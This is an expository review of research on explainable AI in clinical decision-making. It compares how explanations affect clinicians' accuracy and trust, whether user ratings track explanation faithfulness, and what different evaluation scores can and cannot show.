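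In an experiment that Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023, clinicians used AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on urological images, reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly in this experiment. Their training therefore did not fully protect them from bad advice.

### Making better decisions

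Testing whether explanations help people decide requires comparing explained advice with the same advice unexplained, because advice alone often improves decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports this comparison on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

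Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. A little algebra shows why this matters. Take the yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI disagree. Suppose the AI is right on a share $p$ of them and the person accepts its advice on a share $a$, regardless of whether it is right. The person's final accuracy on these questions is

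$$pa+(1-p)(1-a).$$

If a persuasive explanation raises $a$ from 50% to 70% and the AI is right in 70% of the disagreements, the person's accuracy in those cases rises from 50% to 58%. If the AI is right in 30% of them, accuracy falls to 42%. When the person and the AI are equally accurate overall, each is right in half of the disagreements, and accuracy stays at 50% however much the person defers. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without helping the person tell good advice from bad, as long as the AI is the better judge. In that case, the person would do even better by always adopting the AI's answer.

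Studies of clinicians have mostly found that the advice helps much more than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images:

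| | Neurosurgeons' accuracy | Sonographers' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 82.5% | 23.5 days |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% | 15.7 days |
| With prediction and explanation | 88.5% | 14.3 days |

The reduction of 1.4 days after the explanations was not significant either, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. In the neurosurgeons' study, readers saw the explanations last, so part of the small gain could come from looking at the same scan again. The sonographers' model compares images with prototypes as part of its design, so its explanations are not strictly post-hoc.

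Neither study shows that explanations are useless. With ten readers, a real improvement of a day or two would be hard to detect, and an average can hide a benefit for some readers and a loss for others. Expertise may partly determine who benefits. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* states its main finding in its title, but that finding concerns correct advice, and by the algebra above, encouraging someone to take correct advice can only help.

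Language models complicate the comparison because their advice and their explanation can arrive in the same text. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment that dealt with this by giving groups of physicians different formats. No advice was given to 24 physicians, while 24 received a model's standard output, 30 received a list of possible diagnoses, and 23 received step-by-step reasoning. A comparison with the no-advice group measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Testing whether the reasoning itself helps requires comparing the step-by-step group with the other groups that received advice.

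The evidence on medical images also varies in quality. The systematic review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured opinions instead of decisions.

### Liking and trusting an explanation

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier than measuring whether it helps them. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". On income records, the combination of methods averaged 5.1, the second-highest rating, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. LIME received the highest rating for both kinds of data but had a clear effect on only one.

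They also checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income records was almost the same. The study therefore found no evidence that ratings are related to usefulness, though there might be a weak relationship. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) extends the warning to simplified tasks that stand in for the real one. For example, doctors who like a program's explanations, or who can predict its output, won't necessarily make better decisions.

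Experts' approval of an explanation does not show that it is faithful to the model. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, specialists looked at five cases in which a model had correctly classified people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. They judged both the prediction and the explanation to be correct in 71% of responses, and accepted only the prediction in another 14%. The specialists were comparing the explanations with medical knowledge, since they could not see what the model had done. When they rejected only the explanation, it may have misdescribed the model, or it may have accurately described a strange way of reaching the right answer.

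People with expertise are harder to persuade. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes a dermatology study in which a language model gave plausible reasons based on unclear features of the skin. These reasons could convince people without medical knowledge, but clinicians tended to resist explanations that conflicted with their own judgment. Their resistance protects patients when the AI makes an error the clinician can recognise. It would also lead a clinician to reject a faithful explanation of a model that had found a valid but unfamiliar sign of disease.

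### Clinicians' responses to Doctor XAI

The researchers behind Doctor XAI, the system that explains predictions from hospital records, later tested its explanations on healthcare workers. In Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, participants read a patient's history and estimated the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack, from 0% to 100%. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise the estimate. Each participant did this for two similar patients, once with the suggestion alone and once with an explanation as well, in random order.

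The interface showed past diagnoses as dots arranged by visit. With the explanation switched on, blue dots marked the diagnoses that Doctor XAI identified as relevant, and yellow dots marked missing diagnoses that would have changed the AI's suggestion. The explanation also included a short written summary.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

$$\text{WOA}=\frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|},$$

where $I$ is the initial estimate, $F$ the final estimate and $A$ the advice. Panigutti and colleagues used only patients for whom the AI had correctly predicted a heart attack, and they counted that prediction as advice of 100%. If a nurse starts at 40% and moves to 58.6%, her weight of advice is 18.6/60, or 0.31. A value of 0 means that she did not change her estimate.

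This measure ignores the direction of the change, so a nurse who moved from 40% down to 21.4%, away from the advice, would also score 0.31. And it treats a prediction of "yes" as a claim of 100% certainty, so a doctor who put the risk at 80% could agree with the AI completely, leave her estimate unchanged and score 0.

*Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment with more participants. The larger sample appears to include the earlier one, since the papers quote some of the same people, so the two papers' results are not independent.

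| | 2022 paper | 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 28 (5 doctors, 20 nurses, 3 others) | 41 (11 doctors, 26 nurses, 4 others) |
| Median weight of advice, suggestion only | 0 | 0.12 |
| Median weight of advice, with explanation | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Difference in weight of advice | significant (p = 0.002) | significant (p = 0.003) |
| Difference in confidence gained | not significant | not significant |
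| Difference in intention to use the system | not significant | not significant |
| Difference in stated trust | not significant | not significant |

The explanation clearly changed what clinicians did, but it did not clearly change what they said about the system. Panigutti and colleagues treat the weight of advice as an implicit measure of trust, reasoning that people take more advice from those they trust, and conclude that explanations increase trust. They suggest that participants may have been unaware of this influence. They also raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, because participants followed advice more when it was explained, even though many disliked the explanation.

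The blue dots could also have changed clinicians' estimates without affecting their trust in the AI, because they directed attention to certain diagnoses, such as coronary disease, in a crowded record. A clinician who had overlooked one of these diagnoses might raise her estimate for ordinary medical reasons, just as she might if a colleague who had never seen the AI circled it on paper. A control group with randomly placed dots, like the unrelated heat maps in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, would have shown how much of the effect came from the particular diagnoses highlighted.

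The clinicians' comments are more informative than their ratings. In the 2022 paper, more participants left positive comments about the interface with explanations (54%) than about the one without (39%), and over half of them asked for an explanation when they had seen only a suggestion. But many who got an explanation complained that it put too much on the screen. One doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found that it slowed the decision down. In the larger sample, people also found the disease codes confusing and asked for plain language. Some wanted to see the time between visits, or the patient's age, weight, symptoms and family history. Others asked how likely the heart attack was and how often the AI was right, which the system didn't show.

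Some participants saw uses that had little to do with checking the AI. A nurse thought such a tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in hospital when a doctor wanted to send the patient home. Another participant thought it would stop novices making mistakes. With both interfaces, participants also worried about AI replacing human judgment, a concern that Panigutti and colleagues had not expected.

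They then redesigned the interface to show information in stages. A doctor first sees a list of patients and their risk levels, and can ask for a one-sentence explanation of any of them, written without codes. Further clicks show the relevant diagnoses on a timeline and then the full history. Ten members of the research team compared the two designs using standard usability guidelines and found the new one clearer. No clinicians took part, so the researchers don't yet know whether the redesign would change clinicians' decisions. The new version left out the AI's uncertainty because the underlying system did not provide it.

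Doctor XAI's decision tree only approximates the network, and translating the tree into plain language made the explanation less accurate still. In one example, the tree requires the value for diabetic nerve damage, which encodes when doctors recorded it, to be at most 0.34375. The software translates this as "was not diagnosed in the last visit". A patient with that diagnosis in both the second-to-last and third-to-last visits has a value of 0.25 + 0.125, or 0.375, so the translation is true of this patient even though the tree's condition is not met.

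That condition is also puzzling because the absence of a diabetes complication counts as a reason to expect a heart attack, even though diabetes raises the risk of one. A doctor who noticed this couldn't tell whether the network had learned something strange from its data or the tree was an inaccurate description of the network.

The experiment could not answer such questions because it did not vary faithfulness. Every explanation came from the same system, and the researchers did not show anyone an explanation they knew to be wrong. The AI's suggestion was also correct every time, so an explanation that pushed clinicians towards it could only bring their estimates closer to the truth. Panigutti and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on trust might differ when the AI is wrong. If clinicians also gave explained advice more weight in those cases, the explanations would make their estimates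 worse.

### Why a benefit is not evidence of faithfulness

An unfaithful explanation can improve decisions in at least two ways. It can persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right, or it can give them true information about the world. Suppose a network predicts heart attacks from signs that a patient has had many tests, and the explanation software attributes the prediction to coronary disease. The attribution is false, but a nurse who then examines the patient's heart more carefully may well make a better decision.

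Prediction is a stricter test, but it has a similar loophole. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that if a model is often correct, an explanation can help an observer predict its outputs just by helping them find the correct answer, even if the method that wrote the explanation has no information about the model's internals. Hase and Bansal closed much of this loophole by including as many wrong outputs as right ones. *ALMANACS* tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the ones the observer has studied, so that the observer can't succeed just by interpolating between known answers.

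A faithful explanation can also fail to help people. The clear models in the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were completely faithful, yet people missed more of their mistakes than they did with black-box models. A hospital that finds no benefit from an explanation therefore cannot conclude that the explanation is false. It might be accurate but too long, or accurate about something the doctors did not need to know.

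To learn whether faithfulness matters to users, researchers have to change it while keeping everything else the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes an attempt in which clinicians chose insulin doses in ten cases, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with a faulty explanation added. The researchers made these explanations by shuffling the list of features and their contributions so that the numbers were paired with the wrong features, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians relied on the faulty explanations as much as on real ones, the content of the explanations would evidently not have mattered to them.

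A difference between the effects of the genuine and shuffled explanations would be harder to interpret. Experts had reviewed the shuffled explanations to make sure none matched a plausible but rare clinical situation, so these explanations were medically implausible as well as unfaithful. Clinicians could have rejected them without learning anything about the model. A better comparison would use false explanations that make medical sense, such as genuine explanations from a different model that had recommended the same dose. The experiment would also need cases in which the recommended dose was wrong, because that is when doctors most need the explanation to be true.

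## Whether users' judgments and technical scores agree

Developers can evaluate a new explanation method by showing a few good examples, computing technical scores or testing it on people. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review by Meike Nauta and colleagues, counted how many of 312 papers introducing such methods used each kind of evaluation. The papers came from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020, and one paper could use several kinds.

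| Evaluation of the new method | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Selected examples only | 33% |
| Quantitative evaluation | 58% |
| Study with people | 22% |
| Study with experts in the field concerned | about 5% |

Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%. The review covered twelve conferences in machine learning, vision, language and data mining but none in human-computer interaction, so it probably missed many user studies. Still, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes user studies as comparatively rare.

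Some technical scores measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues call these two properties coherence (plausibility) and correctness (faithfulness). Papers measured coherence more often than correctness. They usually measured coherence by comparing the explanation with one that people expected, such as an area marked on a photograph. A program does the comparison, but people decide what counts as the right answer. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes the same practice for text, where researchers compare a method's scores for words with tags from human annotators. This practice risks confirmation bias, according to *AttributionLab* (2023). If a heat map highlights the object that a person would look at, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network relies on that object too.

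### The same explanations scored both ways

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) gave the same test to people and to a neural network that classified faces as angry or happy. They ranked the pixels of each photograph with the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backprop, then showed only the highest-ranked 5%, and gradually more, up to 60%. At each step they measured how well 62 online participants and the network recognised the emotion. People did best with the pixels from Guided Backprop and worst with those from the plain gradient. The network's accuracy gave no clear ranking of the methods, and sometimes the plain gradient came first. Although the full title includes the claim that the two kinds of metric "are not correlated", the paper compares rankings and reports no correlation coefficient.

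The participants were trying to recognise a face, not to predict the network's output, so the winning method was the one whose pixels made the face easiest to see. Guided Backprop is also the method whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. An edge detector that did not use the network at all might have done well with these participants too. The network's own results are also hard to interpret, because a face with 95% of its pixels missing is an out-of-distribution input.

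In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 online participants to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and confidence, and most also saw a heat map or similar photographs. For two heat-map methods, the researchers compared participants' accuracy with three technical scores. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for the other method on both datasets.

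All three technical scores measure how well the map matches a box that people drew around the object. The study therefore compares plausibility with usefulness, and can't show whether more faithful maps help people more. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations only for photographs that the network had labelled correctly. A participant is right about these photographs whenever she accepts the label, so the correlations don't measure whether well-placed maps help people catch the network's mistakes. Only about two people judged each combination of photograph and method, which would make a real relationship look weaker.

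*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) compares people's opinions with a test of faithfulness most directly. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained 24 annotators to rate explanations from 20 methods on a set of 1,000 images, with five annotators for each explanation. Among other things, the annotators judged whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class. The researchers then calculated a removal score for the heat maps, which is high if the network's confidence changes a lot when the highlighted pixels change and very little when the others do.

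| Replacement for removed pixels | Linear correlation with ratings | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy average of neighbouring pixels (ROAD) | 0.029 | −0.047 |
| Black patches | 0.111 | 0.077 |

The correlation of 0.111 was the highest for any question and any replacement, so one score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the other. The data seem to combine different photographs, networks and methods, which could hide a stronger relationship. For example, some objects may be easy to remove whatever the heat map looks like, but people might still prefer the more faithful of two maps of the same photograph. A low correlation also can't show which score is wrong, because, as Sun points out, faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard. But the annotators were explicitly rating agreement with their own reasoning, so there was no strong reason to expect their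 ratings to track what the network did. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that ratings and removal scores measure complementary qualities.

They also trained a program to predict the annotators' ratings and used it to adjust RISE, which normally builds a heat map by testing how the network responds to partly hidden copies of the photograph. When they optimised only for the predicted rating, the heat map highlighted areas without justification and omitted others. In another test, they used the program to choose the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each photograph. The average faithfulness correlation was 0.063 for the chosen explanations and 0.058 for all of them. They take this to mean that developers can make explanations more appealing without making them less faithful, but both values are so close to zero that the explanations were barely faithful to begin with.

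A counterfactual that flips the model's output is automatically true of the model. In Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 participants rated 85 such counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The technical scores measured qualities other than faithfulness, such as how many features changed and how closely the altered case resembled real ones. Their correlations with the ratings were generally weak and varied with the dataset. Combining several scores did not reliably predict the ratings any better.

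These results don't rule out a moderate relationship. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. A formula with seven scores can easily overfit so few cases, which may be why adding scores often made the predictions worse. The participants' answers to the five rating questions were also correlated with each other, so they may mostly reflect one overall impression.

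### Changing only how correct the explanation is

Discussing the heat-map experiment by Colin and colleagues, Baer and colleagues point out a further weakness in comparisons of existing methods. Heat maps from two methods differ in sharpness, size and complexity as well as in faithfulness, and any of these could affect how people respond. The experiment found no clear link between technical scores and people's ability to predict the network's behavior. On some datasets, people did worse with the maps that had better scores.

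Baer and colleagues therefore made their own explanations so that they could control how correct they were. They generated curves of 200 points that wandered at random, and added a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random place. An imaginary AI labelled a curve "A" if it had the added peak and "B" if it had the added valley. The random part of the curve had similar peaks and valleys, so people needed a heat map to show them where to look. Some participants saw a map that marked the added peak or valley correctly, and others saw one that was shifted so that only part of it covered the right area. Each of the 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's labels for 20 more.

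| Share of the highlighted area that was correct | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels predicted correctly | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |

Guessing would get 50% of the labels right. When 70% or less of the area was correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly, and people's performance did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The effect of going from 100% to 85% is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a loss of 15 points or with none. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold below which an explanation no longer helps and further errors do no more harm.

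The threshold probably depends on the task. In this experiment, a 30% shift moves the map by nine points and cuts off one side of the peak, so people may see a slope instead of a peak. A heat map of a dog could shift by the same proportion and still obviously be on the dog. The experiment is still good evidence that correctness can affect understanding, because nothing else about the maps changed.

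Participants also rated the explanations, and these ratings were related to the participants' own accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. This exploratory result suggests that a high rating is informative only if the explanation is correct, which a real user usually can't check.

### Is ignorance bliss?

People might judge explanations better if they knew how faithful each one was. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, gave 22 computer science students and 22 doctors this information in the form of an F-score. It builds on the idea, from the "no free lunch" paper of 2022 by some of the same researchers, that an explanation is a simple function $g$ that imitates the black box $f$ near an input. The F-score is the share of nearby inputs on which the two give the same or similar outputs:

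$$F=\Pr_z\bigl(|f(z)-g(z)|<\varepsilon\bigr).$$

Here $z$ is a random input from the neighbourhood, and the user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$. An F-score of 0.95 means the explanation matches the model on 95% of nearby inputs. The F-score therefore measures local fidelity and has the same limits as fidelity in general.

Han and colleagues asked participants to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to recommend, and told them that every model was 97% accurate. The models didn't exist, and the researchers drew the heat maps themselves, placing the highlights either on the features an expert would use or somewhere irrelevant. They gave each map a very high or very low F-score. Participants saw all four combinations for each of three tasks and rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

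The tasks let Han and colleagues control who was an expert. They taught the students, but not the doctors, how to tell male from female monarch butterflies, and they taught both groups how to tell monarchs from viceroys, another species. They taught neither group to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on an X-ray, which the doctors already knew how to do.

The table shows how much the average recommendation rose when the map was sensible instead of misplaced, and when the F-score was high instead of low. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correcting for the study's 36 tests.

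| Comparison | Butterfly sex: doctors (laypeople) | Butterfly sex: students (taught) | Butterfly species: the two taught groups | X-rays: students (laypeople) | X-rays: doctors (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible map, when F-score is high | −0.10 | 1.50* | 1.63*, 1.25* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Sensible map, when F-score is low | 0.25 | 1.05* | 1.47*, 0.95* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
| High F-score, when map is sensible | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05, 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
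| High F-score, when map is misplaced | 0.80* | 0.05 | −0.11, 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

(The paper gives the threshold for significance as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014, and the asterisks match that figure.)

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness and experts base theirs on agreement with what they know. The evidence about experts is strong, since all eight effects of a sensible map were significant for the expert groups and none of the effects of the F-score were. The doctors also tended to comment on whether the map highlighted the relevant anatomy, which fits this pattern.

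The evidence about laypeople is much weaker: only one of the F-score's four effects was significant. On the X-rays, the students' recommendations barely changed with either factor. When the map was sensible, the doctors responded more to the F-score than the students did (0.82 points versus 0.32), although the doctors' result narrowly missed significance.

Direct comparisons between the groups gave similar results. On the X-rays, doctors rated the model with a faithful and sensible explanation 0.90 points higher than students did, and the model with an unfaithful and misplaced one 0.55 points lower. On identifying the sex of butterflies, the students, who had been taught the task, rated the model with the faithful and sensible explanation 0.95 points higher than the doctors did. No other differences were significant on these two tasks, or on the task that both groups had been taught.

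Han and colleagues attribute the experts' behaviour to a cognitive bias and say that laypeople correctly focus on faithfulness. This is too generous to the laypeople, because the F-score is a rating of the explanation, while the participants were rating the model. Suppose a map with an F-score of 0.95 highlights a patient's shoulder when the software diagnoses pneumonia. The map probably shows what the software is using, which is the wrong part of the image, so the doctor has good reason to reject the software. A high F-score by itself is no reason to recommend a model, especially for someone who can't tell whether the map makes sense.

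The experts mistakenly kept responding to where the map's highlights were even when its F-score was very low. A map with an F-score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model. On the X-rays, doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when such a map was sensible, compared with 1.81 points higher when the F-score was high, so they did discount the map somewhat. A sensible map had a smaller effect at the low F-score in all four expert groups, but Han and colleagues did not test whether this reduction was significant.

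The students and doctors also had a reliable faithfulness score to help them, which most users never see. The study shows how people use such a score, but not whether they can recognise a faithful explanation without one.

### Whether human judgment belongs in a measure of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users' judgments don't show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. People also can't provide correct explanations for a program to use as a standard. They can mark what a model ought to use, but an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. If a network diagnoses pneumonia in a healthy lung, a radiologist has no pneumonia to mark, yet this is when a developer most needs to know what the network used.

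They also reject users' success at a task as a measure, because explanations that merely look better when the model is right will improve people's performance. The studies above support their case in practice. People did best with pixels from a method that barely responds to a network's weights, and a heat map optimised for approval began to highlight the wrong things.

Biessmann and Refiano assume that interpretability is tied to a human observer, so they want researchers to evaluate it where people and machines interact. A list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but it would explain nothing to a doctor. A short explanation may also fail if its reader takes it to mean something its designer did not intend, as an applicant might with the two values of 0.5 in the AND and OR loan models. A removal test is based on one interpretation of the numbers, and only a test on people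 can show whether they interpret them that way.

Simulatability tests can involve users without asking for their opinions of an explanation. Participants predict the model's output, and researchers check those predictions against the actual output. Jacovi and Goldberg object to people judging the quality of explanations, but they describe this kind of test, forward simulation, as a way to measure fidelity when an explanation can't produce outputs by itself. The participant in effect turns the explanation into a surrogate model, and her predictions are data about what the explanation conveys.

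If a test controls for guessing and prior knowledge, a good result is evidence that the explanation conveyed something true about the model's behaviour. A bad result is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many participants stayed close to chance even when the heat map was fully correct. Baer and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that the map showed people where to look but not what to look for. Only 14 of the 51 people in that group could name the pattern that determined the labels. If the researchers hadn't known that the maps were correct, they might have concluded that the maps were unfaithful. Researchers can check for this by also testing people on known-correct explanations in the same format. If people fail with these too, the problem may well be the format or the task.

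Prediction also doesn't establish how the model works inside. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the labels accurately but described the wrong pattern, and a person could likewise predict a language model's sums while believing a false account of how it adds. Jacovi and Goldberg are therefore right that people's approval can't measure faithfulness, and their critics are right that faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation fit for use. Each kind of score supports a different claim:

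| Score | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of trust or satisfaction | People find the explanation convincing | Whether it is true of the model |
| Overlap with areas that people marked | The explanation agrees with human knowledge | Whether the model uses those areas |
| Fidelity and removal scores | The explanation fits the model's outputs on the inputs tested | Whether people understand it correctly |
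| People's predictions of the model's outputs | The explanation tells people something true about its behaviour | Whether the model works that way inside |
| People's performance at their own task | The explanation is useful | Whether it helped because it was true |

### The practical risks

A doctor deciding whether to rely on software that reads X-rays faces a different risk depending on whether its explanations are faithful and whether they convince her:

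| | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | She may assume that the software works just as sensibly for other patients | She may dismiss a true warning that it relies on a marker at the edge of the image, or reject a valid sign of disease that she doesn't know |
| **Unfaithful** | She may trust software that relies on something else, with nothing to prompt her to check | She may reject good software for a fault that it doesn't have, or stop reading explanations |

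Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an unfaithful but convincing explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on its truth. User ratings don't protect against this, because they only show which explanations people find convincing. Suppose 40 of 100 explanations are unfaithful and people find 50 of the 100 convincing. If their approval is unrelated to faithfulness, as the near-zero correlations in the study by Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest, a developer who keeps only the convincing explanations will keep about 20 unfaithful ones. The proportion is still about 40%, but people are now inclined to believe every unfaithful explanation that remains. A developer should therefore test for faithfulness first, and then use studies with people to choose among the explanations that pass.
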